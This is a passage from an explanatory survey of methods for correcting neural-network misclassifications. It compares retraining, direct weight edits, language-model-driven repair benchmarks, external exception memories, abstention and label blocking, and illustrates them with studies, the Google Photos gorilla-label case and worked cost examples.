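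The tasks in the third row mixed edits that were impossible within the limits with others that were merely difficult. All three Claude models scored about 0.5, which Marasini and colleagues equate with random guessing. Sotoudeh and Thakur's solver, by contrast, can prove that a given layer has no repair. An owner who asks a language model for an impossible correction may get an edit that only damages the network.

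A language model can correct a network much better when it knows what caused the error. In *Weight-space programming and mechanistic interpretability for model editing in particle physics* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 had to remove a flaw from a physics network. The remaining error was 0.33 when Claude could only query the correct predictions, and 0.12 and 0.08 in two versions of the test that gave it more information about the flaw.

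The newest benchmark, *Bench the Weights* (2026), gives better results. Faro, Lopardo and colleagues planted two or three bugs in each of 42 public networks with up to 230 million parameters, altering at most 3% of the weights. A language model had 25 minutes and 50 runs of each network to improve it, without gradients and without being told that anything was wrong. GPT-6.2 Astra recovered 80% of the lost performance on average, while most of the 19 models recovered between 10% and 38%. The models usually found the bugs, but often undid a correct change because it did not raise the score until they had corrected the other bugs too. More time greatly helped Gemini 4 Neon, which recovered 25% in the standard test and 83% in two hours.

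Each of these networks had worked properly before Faro and colleagues altered it, so exact values that would restore it were known to exist. Ordinary misclassifications come from training, so there may be no earlier, correct weights to recover.

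## Retraining and direct edits measured side by side

Most of the experiments described so far compare a new method with a few others, on networks and data that its inventors chose. You et al. tested 16 methods under the same conditions. Six adjust the whole network, mostly by retraining or fine-tuning. The other ten are nearly all direct edits. Two change particular layers and eight change particular units or weights.

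### Sixteen methods on five datasets

The five networks classify handwritten digits, faces (in two classes), CIFAR-10, CIFAR10S (a version of CIFAR-10 that mixes colour and grey pictures), and ImageNet. Before correction, their accuracy ranged from 65.5% to 97.9%. You et al. split the usual test pictures in half, making one half available to the methods as a repair set and keeping the other for the final scores. They used a separate validation set to choose which version of each corrected network to keep, and ran every method three times. Some earlier studies had used test pictures for the repair itself.

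| What the methods change | Test errors corrected | Relative change in accuracy | Negative flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 14.82% | +0.17% | 1.94% |
| Particular units or weights | 7.32% | −1.01% | 1.72% |
| Particular layers | 5.99% | −0.50% | 0.94% |

The first column is a share of the errors and the last is a share of all test pictures, so one can't be subtracted from the other. The digit classifier, for example, made 105 errors on 5,000 test pictures. Apricot, which trains 20 extra networks on parts of the data and moves the original weights towards those of the networks that give the right answers, corrected 74% of the errors, or about 78 pictures. It also made correct answers wrong on 0.39% of all test pictures, or about 20.

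These averages leave out some of the worst results. In five cases, a whole-network method lowered accuracy by more than 10%, and You and colleagues marked the network as corrupted and gave no score. No direct edit failed this badly. Another 12 combinations of method and dataset produced no result, usually because the method didn't suit the network, so the averages cover 63 of the 80 possible cases. The 5.99% figure for layers comes from only six cases. It would be much lower without the result for 3M-DNN on faces, which corrected 17% of the errors but reduced accuracy by 1.7%.

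The printed results also don't quite match the summary. Averaging them within each dataset and then across datasets reproduces the summary's repair rates for units and layers, but gives 17.8% for the whole-network methods instead of 14.82%. The ranking is the same either way.

Methods rarely corrected more than 5% of the errors without lowering accuracy. You et al. count 11 such cases out of 63, ten of them with whole-network methods, but their table seems to contain 12, 11 of them with whole-network methods. Seven of the 12 involve the small digit classifier, and only one involves ImageNet.

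### Results on ImageNet

Nine of the 16 methods produced a usable result on the ImageNet network, DenseNet121, which had an accuracy of 71.7%. The times are for a machine with two RTX 3090 graphics cards.

| Method | Errors corrected | Correct answers broken, as a share of all pictures | Change in accuracy, points | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSGMix (whole network) | 12.96% | 3.51% | +0.16 | 25.5 hours |
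| DeepRepair (whole network) | 4.86% | 1.02% | +0.36 | 35.4 hours |
| HUDD (whole network) | 0.68% | 0.18% | +0.01 | 12.1 hours |
| INNER (units) | 8.93% | 5.30% | −2.15 | 2.2 hours |
| I-REPAIR (weights) | 6.71% | 3.33% | −1.43 | 144.5 hours |
| Arachne (weights) | 0.34% | 0.11% | −0.02 | 7.7 hours |
| DISTRREP (weights) | 0.20% | 1.32% | −1.27 | 3.3 hours |
| CARE (units) | 0% | 0% | 0 | 65.1 hours |
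| GenMuNN (weights) | 0% | 0% | 0 | 2.4 hours |

FSGMix uses the failures to decide how to alter copies of the training pictures, and then fine-tunes on them. Before correction, the network misclassified 28.3% of the pictures, and 12.96% of that is 3.67%. Subtracting the 3.51% that FSGMix broke gives a gain of 0.16 points, which is the reported change. (INNER's figures agree less well, since the first two imply a loss of 2.8 points.)

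FSGMix therefore corrected the network's answers on about 917 of the 25,000 test pictures and broke about 878 that had been right. Much of this may be chance, since Yan and colleagues found that networks trained on identical data also differ in which pictures they get wrong. The 16-method comparison didn't include ordinary training without the repair set, so we can't tell how much of the change the repair set caused. DeepRepair, which restyles training pictures to resemble the failures, corrected fewer errors but made 1.35 corrections for every answer it broke. HUDD groups the failures by their internal heatmaps and retrains on similar pictures. It had almost no effect here, but on CIFAR10S it corrected 28.6% of the errors and raised accuracy from 65.5% to 68.8%.

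Direct edits are not reliably faster either. I-REPAIR took six days on ImageNet, about 12 times as long as HUDD. On the smaller networks, the two layer methods took from 13 seconds to just over four minutes, whereas Apricot took 14 to 227 hours.

Some corrections had side effects that accuracy doesn't measure. HUDD made all five networks easier to fool with adversarial inputs, though only slightly on ImageNet. On the face classifier, 3M-DNN increased a measure of unequal treatment between racial groups by 44%, while INNER reduced it by 34%. No method was among the best on every measure.

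### Why other studies favour direct edits

You and colleagues measured how well a correction generalises to unseen errors of every kind. Their repair sets were large and mixed. Half of the CIFAR10S test pictures, for example, would contain roughly 3,400 errors with many different causes. A method that changes a few weights has little chance of correcting all of these. Provable repair guarantees corrections only for the listed inputs or regions, and You and colleagues report no scores for those. REASSURE corrected only 6.67% of the unseen errors on digits, but its patches could still have worked perfectly on the digits they were built for.

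The study also tested few provable methods. Its list of 36 published methods includes APRNN and Sotoudeh and Thakur's decoupled repair, but neither is among the 16 that the team could reproduce, adapt and test. For 3M-DNN, which uses verification software to search for small changes, the team repaired only one part of each network because of the computing time.

Earlier experiments in which direct edits did well usually measured something else:

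| Demand | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | Sotoudeh and Thakur, 752 photographs | The solver and fine-tuning both corrected all of them |
| Locality, without old examples | The same photographs | The best layer edit lost 5.3 points, fine-tuning 13.4 to 15.4 |
| Locality, with the original data for retraining | Fu and Li, 50 photographs | The last-layer edit lost 14.2 points; retraining lost 1.0 but left two errors |
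| Generalisation, errors with one known cause | Santurkar and colleagues, altered objects and backgrounds | The edit corrected errors in other classes; fine-tuning usually added some |
| Generalisation, errors of many kinds | You and colleagues, five datasets | Whole-network methods corrected about twice as many errors |

The results for locality depend mainly on which method had access to old examples. When Hsu and colleagues gave fine-tuning and the direct edit the same sentences to preserve, the edit had no consistent advantage. Generalisation depends on whether the errors share a cause that an engineer can identify. An edit that makes a network treat snow as road can improve its accuracy on every vehicle class at once, but it won't correct a misclassified squirrel on a rock.

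### Why practitioners rarely use these tools

*Navigating the Testing of Evolving Deep Learning Systems* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 22 developers about testing networks that change over time. According to the later comparison of 16 methods, it found two reasons companies had not adopted repair tools. Developers didn't trust the reported results, because every method came with its own datasets and test conditions. They also feared that a tool aimed at correctness would damage robustness, fairness or compatibility with the previous version. The comparison suggests both concerns were reasonable.

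In *Faulty or Ready?*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2023) asked 18 people who worked with machine learning in industry or public organisations to examine a hypothetical image classifier and decide whether to deploy it or correct it first. Most didn't know the research on debugging models, and they overlooked some kinds of failure.

In *An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks*, Zohra and Johnson (2025) report doubts about tools that test, debug and repair a network all at once. One interviewee said that the more such a tool does, the more assumptions it requires, and the sooner one of them fails. The same person once found that a model did badly on names associated with a certain ethnicity, and responded by collecting more such names and retraining. Another said that most bad outputs came from badly formatted inputs, which no change to the weights would correct. The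 study is weak evidence about industry because it has only four interviews so far, all with academic researchers.

*An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues, 2025) describes Fujitsu's test of direct edits on its own data, 10,186 pictures of cars in seven classes, intended for security applications. Many of Fujitsu's customers aren't IT experts and expect a correction to work like a repair to ordinary software, without breaking anything that worked before. The team used a simplified version of NeuRecover, Fujitsu's own method and one of the 16 in the comparison, because the full version needs a record of the network's training, which nobody had kept.

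The method searches for new values of selected weights and scores each candidate. Leaving out the terms for the loss, the score is

$$\frac{\text{errors corrected}}{\text{errors listed}} + \alpha\,\frac{\text{correct answers preserved}}{\text{correct answers sampled}}.$$

The team tried 66 combinations of settings, with ten runs for each. For pictures of cars from the front or back, it found settings that kept every correct answer in the targeted group correct, but overall accuracy barely rose. For partly hidden cars, it kept overall accuracy steady but could not avoid making some correct answers wrong. When the team required every correct answer in both the training and test data to stay correct, the search fixed very few errors, sometimes one and sometimes none. With some settings, the search returned almost the original weights.

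Sampling more correct answers gave worse results. With $\alpha = 6$ and 500 sampled answers, breaking one of them lowers the score by 0.012. With 1,000, the penalty is only 0.006, so the search accepts more broken answers. Doubling the sample would therefore require doubling $\alpha$ to keep the same penalty per broken answer. The score also counts every correction equally, so the search favours errors that are easy to correct over rare ones that may matter more to the customer. Nakagawa and colleagues suggest weighting errors by difficulty and importance.

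### Corrections outside the network

An owner can also correct a network's answers without changing its weights, most simply by adding a table of exceptions. *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024), an interview study of machine-learning engineers, reports that they put manual rules and guardrails around deployed models.

An external memory extends each exception to similar inputs. Let $h(x)$ be the hidden features of an input $x$, and $k_i$ the stored features of the $i$-th known error, whose correct class is $y_i$. The system answers

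$$y_i \quad \text{if } \lVert h(x) - k_i \rVert \le \varepsilon,$$

and otherwise uses the network's own answer. (If several entries match, it takes the closest.) Every input farther than $\varepsilon$ from all the stored features keeps exactly the same answer, so this rule has a locality guarantee that few weight edits can match. An engineer can also delete one entry without affecting the rest, while removing one of several overlapping weight edits is harder. For 200 errors with 768 features each, the memory holds 153,600 numbers.

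Choosing $\varepsilon$ is difficult. If it is too small, the memory corrects little beyond the stored examples, and if it is too large, the memory overrides correct answers. GRACE, the language-model editor built on this principle, failed on reworded questions because it matches inputs so narrowly. SERAC learns when a stored correction applies, but it can also get this wrong.

With abstention, the network passes an input to a person instead of answering when its confidence is low. Suppose a classifier makes 500 errors on 10,000 pictures, and 300 of them are among the 1,000 pictures with the lowest confidence. If people classify those 1,000 correctly, 200 errors remain among the other 9,000, and the error rate on the automatic answers falls from 5% to 2.2%. At 30 seconds per picture, checking the 1,000 pictures takes 8.3 hours. Abstention doesn't help with the squirrel that the network classified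 as a sea lion with 99% confidence, because almost any usable threshold would let that answer through.

Combining the old and corrected networks can limit new errors. You and colleagues tried five ways of doing this on five of their corrected networks. For Apricot's face classifier, whose results they present as typical, all five reduced the damage to fairness, robustness and previously correct answers while keeping accuracy fairly high. The simplest way, soft voting, averages the two networks' probabilities, but it can also undo the correction. Suppose squirrel and sea lion are the only two classes, and the old network gives the squirrel a 1% chance of being a squirrel while the corrected one gives it 90%. The average is 45.5%, so the squirrel is still classified as a sea lion. The corrected network would need more than 99% confidence to change the result. Hard voting gives each network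 one vote and, when they disagree, uses the answer of the more confident one, which here is the old network at 99%. Running both networks also roughly doubles the computation for every input.

### How Google Photos removed a label

In June 2015, Google Photos labelled pictures of Jacky Alciné, a Black web developer, and a friend as "gorilla", as he told WNYC in *Why Google 'Thought' This Black Woman Was a Gorilla* (2015). In a Wired article from January 2018, preserved in the AI Incident Database, a Google spokesperson confirmed that the company had blocked "gorilla" from searches and image tags after the incident, and that it also blocked "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey".

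The block was still there in 2023, when The New York Times reported in *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (2023) that neither company's app could find gorillas. The test used 44 pictures of people, animals and objects, according to PetaPixel's *Google’s Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023). Google's app found the cats and kangaroos, but searches for gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans and monkeys returned nothing, although some of the pictures showed primates. Google has since added a search that uses its Gemini models, so the 2023 result may no longer describe what users see. In March 2026, it promised a simple switch back to the classic version, according to Ars Technica's *After complaints, Google will make it easier to disable gen AI search* (2026).

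Blocking a label takes effect immediately and ensures that no photograph of a person carries it, whatever the network computes. But it doesn't make the network recognise the person. If the software used the class with the next-highest logit instead, that might be "chimpanzee", which would be just as offensive. This may be why Google blocked the related labels too. The block also removes every correct use of the label, so a wildlife photographer can't find pictures of gorillas by searching for the animal's name.

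Whether that loss is acceptable depends on how much worse the offensive error is than a missing label. Suppose Google wanted to restore the label only if fewer than one in a million pictures of people received it. By the rule from the section on labels, Google would need to test about three million pictures of people without a single such error to show this with 95% confidence. For a feature that few users would miss, leaving the label out is a much smaller loss than the expense of this test, and one more embarrassing error could be a larger loss than either.

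### Choosing a remedy in three cases

The three cases below are invented, but each uses a check that an owner could run.

A website's filter classifies a charity's logo as a weapon and blocks it. The owner can fix this without retraining or a solver. The same file keeps returning, so the owner should first add an exception for exact copies. The owner must match resized and cropped copies by their features. Suppose 100 such copies all lie within a distance of 0.8 from the original, and none of a million randomly chosen archived uploads lies within 1.0. Setting $\varepsilon$ to 1.0 covers all 100 copies and changes none of the filter's answers on the archived uploads, so with 95% confidence it affects fewer than about three in a million uploads like those in the archive.

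If real weapons are at the same distance as the copies, no value of $\varepsilon$ separates them. The features entering the last layer may then be too similar for a last-layer edit to separate them either. In that case the owner should fine-tune earlier layers on the copies, mixed with pictures of weapons and other old examples.

**A recurring type of failure.** A wildlife app receives 10,000 pictures a week, of which 100 show squirrels at feeders, and it calls 60 of those squirrels hummingbirds. The owner has the original data and collects 300 pictures of squirrels at feeders, keeping 100 of them for testing. Retraining and a last-layer edit each take less than a day to try, and the tests suggest these weekly results:

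| | Retraining | Last-layer edit |
|---|---|---|
| Squirrels at feeders corrected | 45 | 30 |
| Other errors corrected | 60 | 0 |
| Correct answers broken | 50 | 10 |
| Net gain | 55 | 20 |

Retraining is better if all errors matter equally. But users may have learned to trust the answers that it breaks. If breaking a correct answer does $c$ times as much harm as correcting a wrong one does good, the net gains are $105 - 50c$ for retraining and $30 - 10c$ for the edit. Retraining is therefore better when $c$ is below 1.875, the edit is better between 1.875 and 3, and above 3 both do more harm than good.

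Most of the 60 other corrections might also have arisen by chance, and the next update could undo them. If the product is a medical device whose authorised plan covers only retraining, the cost of a new submission may outweigh any advantage of the edit.

An aircraft network must never choose certain advisories when another aircraft is close. Whether this rule applies depends only on the network's inputs, so a few lines of code can check it each time. Suppose the network scores a strong left turn at 2.1, a weak left turn at 1.8, no turn at 1.5, a weak right turn at 0.9 and a strong right turn at 0.4, and the rule permits only right turns. The code discards the first three and returns the weak right turn. This enforces the rule for every input, provided the code and the measurements are correct.

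The permitted advisory may still be poor, since the network has evidently misclassified the situation. If violations are common, the owner should correct the network too, and if the network has to run without code outside it to enforce the rule, it must satisfy the rule by itself. Fine-tuning on sampled violations is a reasonable start, but it left errors on the slices in Sotoudeh and Thakur's test. The owner therefore needs a proof for the whole region from APRNN, ProRepair or a separate verifier. The proof has to account for rounding on the deployed hardware, and the owner also has to test the network on ordinary encounters to check that the rest of its advice has not become worse. Any later retraining invalidates the proof, but code outside the network continues to enforce the rule.
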